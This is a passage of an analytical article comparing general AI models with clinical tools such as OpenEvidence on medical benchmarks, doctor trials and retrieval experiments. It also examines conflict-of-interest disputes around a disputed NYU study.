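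NOHARM and the NYU study conflict most directly on omissions. In the NYU study, doctors complained about missing content or safety information more often for OpenEvidence than for any other system. On NOHARM, OpenEvidence left out fewer critical actions than the general models. The NYU answers dated from February and the NOHARM results from the summer, so OpenEvidence may have improved in between. The tasks also differed. A specialist's reply to a colleague, the task in NOHARM, should contain a full plan. Important omissions can be identified from NOHARM's list of physician-rated actions, but the NYU raters had no such list.

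### The trial with 101 doctors

ARISE also ran a randomised trial to see whether AI helps doctors write safer plans. The 101 participants were US generalists, mainly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each worked through six cases: two with conventional resources such as internet search and reference works but no AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between doctors. This produced 202 plans under each condition, and the researchers graded them in the same way as the systems' own plans.

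Doctors wrote better plans with AI than without it, but still scored lower than many of the AI systems working alone. They often left out good advice the model gave them. If they had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans, the results would have scored higher than both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it. The model and the doctors evidently made different mistakes.

Only 72 of the 101 doctors ever sent a message in the chat window, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case. Doctors who sent more messages did not write better plans.

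The trial shows that a general model can help a generalist with a specialist's question, at least under test conditions. No group of doctors had to use OpenEvidence, so the trial can't show whether it would have helped more.

### Did doctors prefer OpenEvidence?

OpenEvidence (2026) drew a different conclusion from the trial. In a press release of 20 July, it reported that doctors who were free to use anything used its product for 22.3% of their responses, compared with 19.8% for all "external" AI chatbots combined, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

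These percentages correspond to 45 and 40 of the 202 responses. This difference is compatible with OpenEvidence and the other chatbots being equally popular with doctors, because 85 coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about two-thirds of the time.

The word "external" also excludes an important competitor, the GPT-5.4 chat window that ARISE had provided. The study doesn't state how often doctors used that window when they had a free choice, but its other numbers give a minimum. The 72 doctors who used it did so on 222 cases. Each had only two cases on which GPT-5.4 was the assigned tool, which accounts for at most 144. AI was off limits on the conventional cases, so the remaining 78 or more must be cases on which the doctors had a free choice:

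78 ÷ 202 = 39%

By this count, doctors used GPT-5.4 far more often than OpenEvidence. In its headline, the company called OpenEvidence the "most-used AI resource physicians chose on their own", which is true only if the provided window is excluded. Doctors may have used that window only because it was already open, which is a reason to exclude it but would also make the trial a poor measure of what they prefer in general. The participants may also be unrepresentative of US doctors, because they were recruited through social media and academic mailing lists.

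The same press release said the NOHARM benchmarks "should be taken with a grain of salt", but six weeks later the company was advertising its own NOHARM score.

### Smaller tests of OpenEvidence

In an early comparison in 2024, Low and colleagues, mostly at the company Atropos Health, put 50 clinical questions to five systems and had nine physicians review the answers. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave relevant, evidence-based answers to between 2% and 10% of the questions. OpenEvidence did so for 24%, and Atropos's own product, ChatRWD, for 58%. The general models tested are now several generations old, and Atropos was testing its own product, so the results are a poor guide to how current systems compare. They do help explain why doctors came to expect better answers from tools with access to the literature.

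The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* searched four databases for peer-reviewed evaluations up to January 2026. It describes the evidence as heterogeneous, which makes the results hard to combine into one conclusion.

OpenEvidence has done well on references. Lotan and colleagues gave it 150 standard prompts in five specialties and examined all 4,979 citations in the answers, about 33 per answer. They could not confirm that any reference was invented, and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from prominent journals.

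This is reassuring, because LLMs have often made up references. But the audit didn't check whether the references supported the claims. An answer could cite a real trial in adults to support a dose for children, and the citation would pass. The audit also didn't test a general model, so it can't show that OpenEvidence's references are better than those GPT or Gemini finds through web search.

Several of the same researchers tested how OpenEvidence judges urgency. A separate study had found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of true emergencies. Its advice also shifted when other people in the scenario played down the symptoms. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence tended towards caution instead.

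It is better to err on the side of caution, although a tool that sends too many people to the emergency department wastes their time and the hospital's. The contrast with ChatGPT Health is not enough to judge general models by, because a consumer assistant has its own instructions and audience and may behave quite differently from the same company's model when a doctor uses it.

### A perfect score on MedQA

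In September 2026 OpenEvidence published scores for Darwin, the most advanced of its four new models. TechTarget reported that Darwin correctly answered all 660 MedQA questions it was given. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

These scores are so high that the exam can barely separate the systems any more. They span only 0.9 percentage points, compared with nine points between the best and worst of the five systems in the NYU study. Claude missed two questions, Gemini five and GPT six.

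By McNemar's test, Darwin's lead is weak evidence that it is the better system. Darwin made no mistakes, so every question on which it differed from a rival counts in its favour. Two equally good systems would still produce a split as uneven as the two to none against Claude half the time. The probability is 6% for Gemini's five misses and 3% for GPT's six, before any correction for making three comparisons. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least six questions, all in one system's favour. If Claude misses three questions in a thousand, even a perfect rival would need about 2,000 questions to show a significant lead.

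Other influences can easily outweigh such small differences. By a rough estimate from the question-reconstruction experiment, familiar questions add a little under two points to a MedQA score, about twice the range between these four systems. Mistakes in the answer key also affect scores, because a system loses a point for a correct answer when the key is wrong.

Another company, System Health, showed that smaller clinical tools can get a high MedQA score. It used the random seed in the NYU paper to draw the same kind of 500-question sample, followed the same scoring method, and reported 487 correct answers for its own product, the same score as Gemini 3.1 Pro in the NYU study. The company ran the test itself, on public questions.

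Darwin's other scores are easier to compare with those of other systems. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* lists 72.8% on MedXpertQA, a harder exam; 82.7% on HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' conversations with chatbots; and 87.2% on NOHARM. OpenEvidence said Darwin also beat Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 on these tests. Darwin's NOHARM score is only about one point higher than LiSA's from July, and OpenEvidence obtained it after part of the test had become public.

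Most doctors can't use Darwin. The default model, Osler, answers in under five seconds, Sackett in about 30 seconds, and Snow in about five minutes. The company says Darwin's abilities will pass to these three over time, but a perfect score for Darwin doesn't show how well Osler answers doctors today. No independent test of any of the four seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

OpenEvidence cautioned that benchmarks test a model working alone, while doctors use it as an aid to judgment. In July, its founder, Daniel Nadler, had told Palmer that researchers could have API access case by case, provided they ran no multiple-choice benchmarks.

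### Task, date and sponsor

| Test | Who ran it | Clinical tools tested | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clinical questions, 2024 | Mostly Atropos Health staff | ChatRWD, OpenEvidence | Both clinical tools |
| NOHARM, December 2025 | ARISE | LiSA, Glass Health | LiSA, narrowly |
| NYU study, answers from September 2025 to February 2026 | NYU Langone | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | General models |
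| Real-POCQi, June 2026 | Feng and colleagues, with OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence |
| NOHARM, July 2026 | ARISE | LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health | All four clinical tools |
| Four benchmarks, September 2026 | OpenEvidence | Darwin | Darwin |

A clinical tool won every test that a company selling such a tool helped to run. That is a reason to discount those results, but sponsorship can't explain the whole pattern, because ARISE also found the clinical tools ahead and had no such sponsor.

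The dates fit the idea that clinical tools have improved. OpenEvidence lost when the NYU team tested it between September 2025 and February 2026, and has won every comparison since June. But the general models improved over the same months, so the clinical tools would have had to improve faster. Companies also saw their own results before choosing whether to give ARISE access, so any that expected to do badly could stay out.

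The kind of task fits these results at least as well. General models did best on exam questions, conversations written largely for patients, and requests that clinicians had typed into a general chatbot. Clinical tools did best on questions that doctors had asked a reference tool or a specialist. The main exception is HealthBench, where the doctors in Real-POCQi preferred OpenEvidence.

The tests differed in both task and date, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The NYU team could best separate them by putting its private questions to the current version of OpenEvidence and comparing the answers with those from February. UpToDate Expert AI needs a second test even more, because the NYU team's scores seem to be the only independent ones for it.

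## Why might a general model beat a tool built for medicine?

The exam gap probably comes from the underlying models or from the lookup step, and the gap in the doctors' ratings comes partly from how each product writes. The NYU study can't prove either explanation, because it compared finished products and the makers of the clinical tools don't disclose their base models or methods.

The general models had web search switched on, so retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) alone doesn't set the clinical tools apart. The systems may still differ in how often they search. A general model can usually answer without searching, while a product built around RAG normally looks something up for every question.

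### How a lookup can spoil an answer

Suppose a doctor asks what dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, to give an 82-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The US label halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having raised creatinine, a sign of weak kidneys. She meets the first two, so her dose is 2.5 mg twice a day.

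| Step | What the system does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Turns the question into numbers that represent its meaning, and finds passages with similar numbers | Finds passages on apixaban for clots in the leg, where treatment starts at 10 mg |
| Select | Keeps the passages that seem most relevant | Keeps a trial summary that gives only the usual dose, and drops the label |
| Insert | Puts the passages into the model's prompt, next to the question | Surrounds the one useful passage with fifteen useless ones |
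| Write | The model answers from the prompt and from what it learned in training | Overlooks that she meets two conditions, and recommends 5 mg |

A good model might have known the rule from its training and answered correctly without looking anything up. But if the label had changed last month, the model would have had to look it up.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how often such failures happen. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US licensing exam, each with and without RAG. For every question, the search returned 16 passages from sources such as research abstracts, guidelines and textbooks. Eighteen medical experts checked the passages, citations and answers.

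Only 22% of the passages supported anything a correct answer had to contain. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. GPT-4o was also poor at choosing among them, citing 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer.

With RAG, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62%, or by 12 answers out of 200. The drop may be partly due to chance. For example, if RAG introduced errors into 26 error-free answers and removed all the errors from 14 others, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The accuracy of individual statements fell less, by 1.6 percentage points.

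Irrelevant passages did more harm to Llama, the weaker model, than to GPT-4o. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

Both models are old, and the researchers deliberately built a standard RAG system like those they had found in published papers. OpenEvidence may search far better. The experiment makes it plausible that RAG made the clinical tools perform worse, but is not evidence that it did.

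### A textbook as a distraction

The NYU authors cite two earlier experiments on how extra text affects LLMs. In the first, their own group's *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) added one irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question, using a medical term from one of the wrong answers. In one question, a man lies drowsy on the floor, smelling of alcohol, and the added sentence says that his aunt's friend carries candy because she has low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar.

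Such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%, depending on the model. The researchers then replaced them with passages from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, that a search had matched to the question. The change in accuracy ranged from a 10.3% loss to a 1.9% gain, and most models did worse. Even a true passage from a reliable source can therefore mislead a model if it doesn't answer the question.

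Medical training did not reliably protect models from distraction. When questions included irrelevant medical terms, open models lost 10.9% of their accuracy on average, medically trained open models 10.0%, and commercial models such as Claude 3.8%. Of two medical versions of the same Llama model, Meerkat resisted distraction better than the original, but UltraMedical did not. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (2025) reports a similar result for neurosurgery exam questions, where distracting sentences worsened every model's performance and medical training did not reliably help.

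The best predictor of resistance was how well a model did on ordinary MedQA questions. This suggests that a clinical tool with a weaker base model would have less medical knowledge and handle its documents worse.

But exam questions are an unfavourable test for RAG. They already contain every fact about the patient, and they usually cover well-established medicine that LLMs have seen many times. Doctors more often open a reference tool to look up a fact that is easy to forget or has recently changed.

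### When a lookup helps

The second experiment the NYU authors cite shows both the benefit and the danger. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave LLMs 1,294 questions, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the document and checked whether the LLMs followed the altered version. The questions included 249 about drug doses, taken from UpToDate's reference pages.

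GPT-4o, for instance, gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation. It corrected its answer to 30 mg when given the unaltered page. When the researchers changed the page to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but it did not adopt the figure from a page that gave 300 mg.

Across all the questions, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time when its own answer was right and the document was wrong. The early 2024 version of Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models followed the document about 90% of the time.

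These rates allow a rough calculation of when a lookup is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the model already knows the answer, and d the chance that the document is right. If the two are unrelated, adding the document changes GPT-4o's accuracy by about:

0.90 × (1 − p) × d − 0.67 × p × (1 − d)

The first part is the share of answers that the document corrects, and the second is the share it makes wrong. (The 0.67 includes cases in which GPT-4o gave neither its own answer nor the document's.) If the model alone answers 80% of questions correctly and 95% of the documents are right, accuracy rises by 14 points, but it falls by 9 points if those two percentages are swapped.

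The better a model is, the better the documents it is given must be to improve its answers. GPT-4o is two years out of date, and newer models may be harder to mislead, but the trade-off remains for any model that sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one from a document.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. GPT-4o answered 92.2% of MedQA questions correctly on its own, and standard RAG lowered its score however many passages they gave it. To fix this, they used a small model trained on the experts' ratings to remove irrelevant passages. They also searched with the main model's first draft of an answer instead of the original question. For the apixaban question, a draft would probably mention age, weight and creatinine, which would lead the search to the right part of the label.

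With both repairs, Llama's accuracy rose from 52.8% without RAG to 64.8% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on the same set and 6.6 on the harder MedXpertQA, but nothing on three easier tests. These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages, so they slightly overstate the gains. They still show that RAG can help even a strong model when the questions are hard for it.

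If RAG caused the NYU gap, the clinical tools should do worst on standard exam questions and best on obscure or new facts. Their lower MedQA scores fit this, as does OpenEvidence's lead in the Real-POCQi study, whose printed examples are mostly short requests for facts. Only the companies can test this directly, by switching off the lookup in a clinical tool and repeating MedQA.

### A stronger or newer model underneath

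The general models may have led because their makers build the best models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the MIT researcher, told Spichak that general models "often outperform smaller bespoke models" once they are large and complex enough to take in data from specialised fields.

If this is the main cause, a company could close most of the gap by replacing only its base model. The companies may have reasons not to use the strongest model available. OpenEvidence answers millions of queries a month for free, so a small, fast model would save it a lot of money and time. But OpenEvidence nearly tied with Claude on MedQA, so its model probably isn't very weak.

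A related explanation is that general models are updated more often. If a clinical tool runs on a general model that its maker replaces only once or twice a year, its scores should lag behind those of general models and jump after each replacement. Nobody has published the monthly tests that would show this. The existing evidence is against this explanation, since newer general models did no better on MedQA than their predecessors, and OpenEvidence later outperformed even some newer models.

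### Does training on everything help with medicine?

General models learn from all kinds of text, not only the medical text that OpenEvidence says it uses. Doctors' requests often require skills besides medical knowledge, such as ordinary writing skill to explain back pain to a worried patient, or arithmetic to work out an infusion rate.

If general models did better mainly because of the breadth and scale of their training, the clinical tools should nearly match them on pure medical facts and fall behind on everything else. The physicians' ratings roughly fit this, since the systems differed most in clarity, but poor layout would produce the same pattern.

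Scale also costs money. Spichak reports that the paediatrician Joel Selanikio expects the company that spends most on training its medical AI to win eventually. If he is right, a medical company could still win by matching the spending of Google or OpenAI.

### Short answers, citations and caution

Product decisions can lower a medical tool's score even when the tool doesn't lack knowledge. A company may keep answers short because doctors are in a hurry. It may also require a source for every claim, which could make the product omit sensible advice that is too obvious to appear in a paper, such as telling a patient to call back if the pain gets worse. Restricting a product to one reference work, as Wolters Kluwer does, also makes refusals more likely.

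If these choices caused the gap, the same system should score much higher with new instructions but the same model and documents. Its omissions should mostly be ordinary advice of this kind, and the questions it refuses should be ones its sources don't cover. The gap should also shrink when every answer has the same layout. The Real-POCQi result fits this last prediction, but too much else had changed to attribute the result to the uniform layout alone.

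Product choices are a good explanation for part of the gap on HealthBench and in the physicians' ratings. They don't explain Gemini's large lead on MedQA well, because a system there only has to pick the right letter and gains nothing from a longer or tidier answer. The base model and the lookup are the obvious candidates for explaining that lead.

Outside researchers could partly separate those two without the companies' help. They could ask OpenEvidence a set of questions, then give Gemini the same questions and the papers OpenEvidence cited, with web search off. If Gemini answered better than OpenEvidence from the same papers, the weakness would be in OpenEvidence's model or instructions. If Gemini did worse with the papers than without them, the papers would be the problem.

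### When general models overtook medical ones

A few years ago, models trained on biomedical papers, such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, beat general models. All of these models were small, and training a small model only on medical text avoids using its limited capacity on other subjects.

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that a general model could beat one tuned for medicine. The strongest medical model at the time was Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with additional training on medical questions. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, used OpenAI's GPT-4 without any such training and changed only how they prompted it, a method they called Medprompt.

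For each exam question, Medprompt finds similar questions in a training set and shows them to GPT-4 as worked examples, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4 then answers the new question several times, with the choices in a different order each time, and its most frequent answer becomes the final one. With Medprompt, GPT-4 became the first model to score above 90% on MedQA, making 27% fewer errors than the best specialised system. It also set records on all nine medical question sets in the comparison. To guard against tailoring the prompts to the test, the researchers kept a fifth of each set hidden until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest.

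Nori and colleagues emphasised that Medprompt needs no medical expertise, and they also used it for law and accounting exams. In the medical tests, though, it searched for medical questions with known answers to use as worked examples, so it relied on a kind of retrieval itself. The follow-up *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes Medprompt as a way to adapt a general model to a specialised field while the model runs, instead of through further training.

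The comparison also has the same weakness as the NYU study. GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 had different base models, so GPT-4 may have won because it was stronger to begin with. A fair test of medical training needs two versions of one model, one with the training and one without. Vishwanath and colleagues had such versions in the distraction experiment, where the medically trained Llamas scored higher on ordinary MedQA questions than the original Llama. So medical training can improve a model without making it as good as a much stronger general one.

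### Where specialised training wins

The best evidence for specialisation comes from Eric Oermann's own group at NYU Langone. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on predicting what happens to hospital patients. The preprint appeared on 17 November 2025, two weeks before the NYU study went to *Nature Medicine*.

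The researchers trained a family of small models, Lang1, on a mixture of hospital records and internet text. The models used a patient's notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within 30 days, length of stay, other illnesses the patient had, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC. For readmission, this is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who came back than to a random patient who didn't, so random guessing scores 50%.

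Before further training, general and medical models both scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on four of the five tasks. The fifth, predicting deaths, was easier. After the researchers trained the models further on examples with known outcomes, a Lang1 model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat similarly trained general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%. It also worked at a different health system.

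Larger-scale training therefore doesn't give a model the advantage on every task. The internet contains thousands of explanations of heart failure but almost nothing about which NYU Langone patients returned to hospital within a month. Much of Lang1's success also depended on a final round of training on cases with known outcomes, and its earlier training on hospital records made that round more efficient.

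OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI do a very different job. They answer questions from published literature, most of which general models can also read or find. Lang1 shows that private data can matter more than model size, but a search engine for journals doesn't automatically have such data. Wasi (2026), in *Position*, argues more broadly that AI for biomedical language should be specialised, because large all-purpose models are poorly suited to such high-risk work. The Lang1 results support this for hospital predictions, but not for looking up a dose.

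### Medical systems with a general model inside

Google's experimental medical system, AMIE, shows that a general model may need little adaptation for a specialist task. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) built the version described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast general model. They refined it with specialists' feedback on nine cases, had it criticise its own drafts, and gave it search.

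They then tested AMIE on the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without, and specialists compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used it. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

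Cardiologists who used AMIE reported a probably clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases. The trial also had no group using plain Gemini, so we can't tell how much the nine cases and the self-criticism contributed. A general chatbot might have helped the cardiologists almost as much.

Microsoft did make that kind of comparison for its own system, MAI-DxO. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes MAI-DxO as an orchestrator, a program that coordinates LLMs, and says it can work with models from different companies. It has the LLMs play a panel of doctors, with one questioning the patient, another ordering tests and a third challenging the others' conclusions. These roles and the procedure are the parts specialised for medicine.

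*Science* published the results in October 2026. The system began with a patient's first complaint and had to ask for everything else. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The physicians worked alone, on cases that would normally go to specialists or teams.

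The more useful comparison is between the same LLMs with and without the panel. The figures come from UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, and from Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

| Base model | Correct diagnoses alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |
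| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |

The base model matters a great deal. GPT-5 alone beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with the panel. But the panel helped all three models, and GPT-5.5, the newest, did worse than GPT-5 when both worked alone and better when both had the panel. A newer model is therefore not always better on its own, and a good medical system can bring out ability that a short prompt misses.

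The panel can also save money. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases and ordered tests costing an estimated $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO, it was right in 79.9% of cases when tests cost $2,397 per case, and in 85.5% when they cost $7,184.

On more typical emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. Microsoft's explanation, according to Punto Informatico, is that gains shrink as scores approach the maximum. A panel of doctors may also have less to argue about in an ordinary case.

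Systems like AMIE and MAI-DxO make it hard to say what "general" and "specialised" mean. If MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 beats GPT-5 alone, a medical system has beaten a general model, but nearly all of the system's medical knowledge came from that model. If the undisclosed model inside UpToDate Expert AI is a version of GPT, Gemini or Claude, part of the NYU study compared a general model with a closely related model that had different documents and instructions.

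Microsoft also plans to release a base model for healthcare next year, developed with the Mayo Clinic. Running MAI-DxO on that model and on a general model of similar size and age would show what medical training adds.

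## Did conflicts of interest affect the two studies?

Both studies involved people with a stake in the result, but nobody has shown that this changed a rating or a calculation in either. A conflict of interest exists when someone who carries out or pays for research could gain from a particular result. It is a reason to check the work closely, not proof that it is wrong. OpenEvidence accused the NYU authors of hiding such a conflict. The company's own involvement in the Real-POCQi study was a larger conflict than any documented for the NYU authors, although Feng and colleagues disclosed it.

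### OpenEvidence's charge

After the NYU paper was published, Spichak reported, OpenEvidence accused the paper's authors of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". The company said they run a competing medical AI system at their hospital and had asked OpenEvidence for an API to power it. OpenEvidence declined, and then, it wrote on X, "this paper coincidentally appeared." On LinkedIn, the company also said the authors had wanted the right to build a competing product on its infrastructure, according to a summary in Flamehaven's *When Medical AI Benchmarks Move Faster Than Validation*.

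The company wrote to *Nature Medicine*'s editors calling for a retraction and a public apology. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, told Spichak by email that academics had lost their jobs for "far lesser cases of academic malpractice", especially since outside reviewers had pointed out the contamination problem.

Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed the relevant interests under journal and institutional rules. He declined to comment further and did not confirm or deny that anyone had asked for an API.

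Nadler is right that the reviewers raised concerns about contamination. According to the *Peer Review File*, one of them found "fundamental flaws" in the first version. But the authors added RCQ in response, and the journal published the whole exchange. This history supports a complaint about MedQA and HealthBench, but not an accusation that the authors hid the problem.

### Which parts are documented?

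The hospital has its own AI system, the internal GPT, and readers of the paper could learn that it existed because the RCQ questions came from it. It competes with OpenEvidence in the sense that a doctor with a question may use either one.

OpenEvidence also objected that NYU doctors were developing their own clinical LLM, Palmer reported. The team's published research loosely supports this. Besides Lang1, the model for hospital predictions, the preprint cites MedMobile, a small language model with clinical abilities, and CNS-Obsidian, a neurosurgery model that works with images and text, both built by team members. These models don't show that the team planned to sell a rival to OpenEvidence.

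OpenEvidence is the only source for the API request, its purpose and the refusal. Flamehaven, who criticises the study at length, still presents them as an unverified claim by an interested party. OpenEvidence could settle much of this by publishing the correspondence.

The date of the request matters most, but neither Spichak nor Flamehaven gives it. OpenEvidence implies that its refusal led to the paper. The NYU team was already testing the company's product in September 2025 and submitted the first version of the paper on 1 December, so a refusal in early 2026 can't have prompted the study, though one in the summer of 2025 could have.

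Even an early refusal would not prove a motive. Researchers also want API access to test products without typing in every question, and the ARISE team asked OpenEvidence for it for that reason. But if the NYU authors asked for access in order to build a product, they should have told readers, because a failed business approach to a company is relevant to a study that ranks its product near the bottom.

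### What the NYU authors disclosed

In the preprint, Vishwanath and colleagues reported that Oermann had equity in Delvi, MarchAI and Artisight, income from the drug companies Merck and Mirati, and employment at Eikon Therapeutics. He also consulted for the investment firm Sofinnova Partners and for Google. The other authors declared no relevant interests. The preprint lists the US National Cancer Institute, the W.M. Keck Foundation and the South Korean government as funders, and it lists no AI company.

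The published paper's list is shorter, without Delvi, Merck and Mirati. Flamehaven notes that it doesn't mention the relationship OpenEvidence alleges either.

The consulting for Google is the most relevant interest because Google makes Gemini and AI Overview. Gemini came first on both MedQA and RCQ, and AI Overview scored slightly higher than both clinical tools. However, the physicians rated the answers blind, and GPT, in which Oermann declared no interest, came first on HealthBench, so the results don't look arranged to favour Google.

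### Which way would these interests pull?

Google has interests on both sides of the comparison. Its venture capital arm has invested in OpenEvidence, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Három hónap alatt megduplázta értékét az orvosok ChatGPT-je* (2026). OpenEvidence (2026) named Google first among its backers in a press release in March 2026. A result published by a paid adviser to Google could therefore please one part of the company and displease another.

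Anthropic, whose Claude models were in both studies, also works with OpenEvidence. Mint reports that the two companies are offering a free version of OpenEvidence to doctors in about 100 low- and middle-income countries. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

The NYU authors had a reason to hope that specialised models would do better, because they developed MedMobile, CNS-Obsidian and Lang1, which are all specialised medical models. A paper in which general models win makes that work look less worthwhile. However, NYU Langone gives its staff a general model, GPT, so a good score for GPT would support that decision and might matter to anyone responsible for the system. The hospital's use of GPT is a more plausible source of bias than the Google consulting, but a weaker motive than a financial stake in the outcome.

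By November 2026, NYU Langone was also working with OpenEvidence, the company that had accused its researchers. The two announced that they would build OpenEvidence's product into the hospital's electronic health records, so that it can answer questions using the patient's details. Nader Mherabi, the hospital's chief digital officer, praised the collaboration in the announcement. Vishwanath and colleagues had thanked him in their preprint for supporting medical AI research at NYU.

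Avvenire writes that clinicians had already started using OpenEvidence on their own before the formal arrangement. The arrangement suggests that the hospital's management did not see OpenEvidence as a rival to keep out, but it can't show what the authors wanted in 2025. It also creates a new interest that any future NYU comparison should disclose.

Avvenire reports that the Mayo Clinic, which produced a favourable study of OpenEvidence's accuracy on five cases, is an investor in the company.

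### What has *Nature Medicine* done?

*Nature Medicine* published a letter about the study in September 2026 and seems not to have issued a correction, editor's note or retraction by early December. According to Exame, the letter questioned how broadly the conclusions apply, given the limits of the tests. That is a scientific objection, and Exame does not connect it with the conflict-of-interest charge.

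The paper remains as published almost six months after OpenEvidence attacked it. The lack of a correction doesn't clear the authors, because a journal can look into a complaint without announcing it.

A retraction would need stronger evidence than OpenEvidence has made public. *Nature Medicine* retracted a lung cancer trial whose documents did not match. Fierce Biotech reports that the trial's protocol was dated January 2022 but cited articles published later that year and in 2023 and 2024, a discrepancy anyone could check. If the NYU authors left out a relevant interest, the journal could correct the disclosure statement without retracting the study, unless it also found that the interest had distorted the work.

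### OpenEvidence's part in the second study

OpenEvidence had much more to gain from its product doing well than any NYU author is known to have had from it doing badly. It raised additional money from investors in September 2026 and was fighting its competitor Doximity in court over allegations that included trade secret theft and defamation.

The Real-POCQi study has no authors affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company took part in almost every step before the analysis. In their conflict-of-interest statement, Feng and colleagues write that OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, carried it out and paid the doctors who answered. They name three contacts at the company, including Travis Zack, the company's chief medical officer, and Zachary Ziegler, whom Portfolio identifies as a co-founder.

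Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper came out, which would be 15 June. The company sent its first survey emails on 16 June. The outside researchers therefore had about a day to influence which questions the survey used, which doctors received it and what it asked them. They say they agreed to the plan, but the short time suggests that OpenEvidence had already prepared much of it.

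OpenEvidence also decided, just after a damaging result, that the study should happen. Companies can avoid proposing comparisons they expect to lose, so the ones they do propose will tend to favour them. Disclosure can't remove this bias. The conflict-of-interest statement also doesn't cover whether OpenEvidence could have stopped the researchers from publishing a bad result.

OpenEvidence can also influence future studies because it controls access to its API. Nadler told Palmer that the company would provide the API only if it could be "very vocal" in advising researchers on how to test its product properly. Some of that advice may be good, since a company knows its product and can spot an unfair setup. But researchers who need the company's permission for their next study have a reason to accept bad advice too.

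### How well do the designs limit bias?

Blinding prevents raters from knowingly favouring the sponsor, because they don't know which system wrote each answer. Fixing the analysis plan in advance prevents analysts from choosing the most flattering number afterwards. Public data lets critics redo the work.

| Feature | NYU study (RCQ) | Real-POCQi study | Better protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded raters | Yes, but each system kept its own formatting | Yes, with uniform formatting | Real-POCQi |
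| Analysis | RCQ added after the first results; error types defined after reading the comments | Fixed before the analysis; analyst blinded to the systems' names | Real-POCQi |
| Public data | Rating guide and a sample | Questions, answers, ratings and code | Real-POCQi |
| Source of questions | The authors' own hospital | OpenEvidence's users | Neither |
| Versions tested | All answers from the same month | OpenEvidence from June 2026; recent general models | About equal |
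| Access and collection | Researchers typed questions into the clinical tools themselves | OpenEvidence gave API access and ran the survey | NYU |

The fixed plan made a real difference to the Real-POCQi study's headline result because it set the text-only comparison as the main one. OpenEvidence's win difference for verifiability was 26.2 points in that comparison and 59.7 points when doctors could see citations. A company free to choose the main comparison after seeing the results would have had good reason to advertise the larger number.

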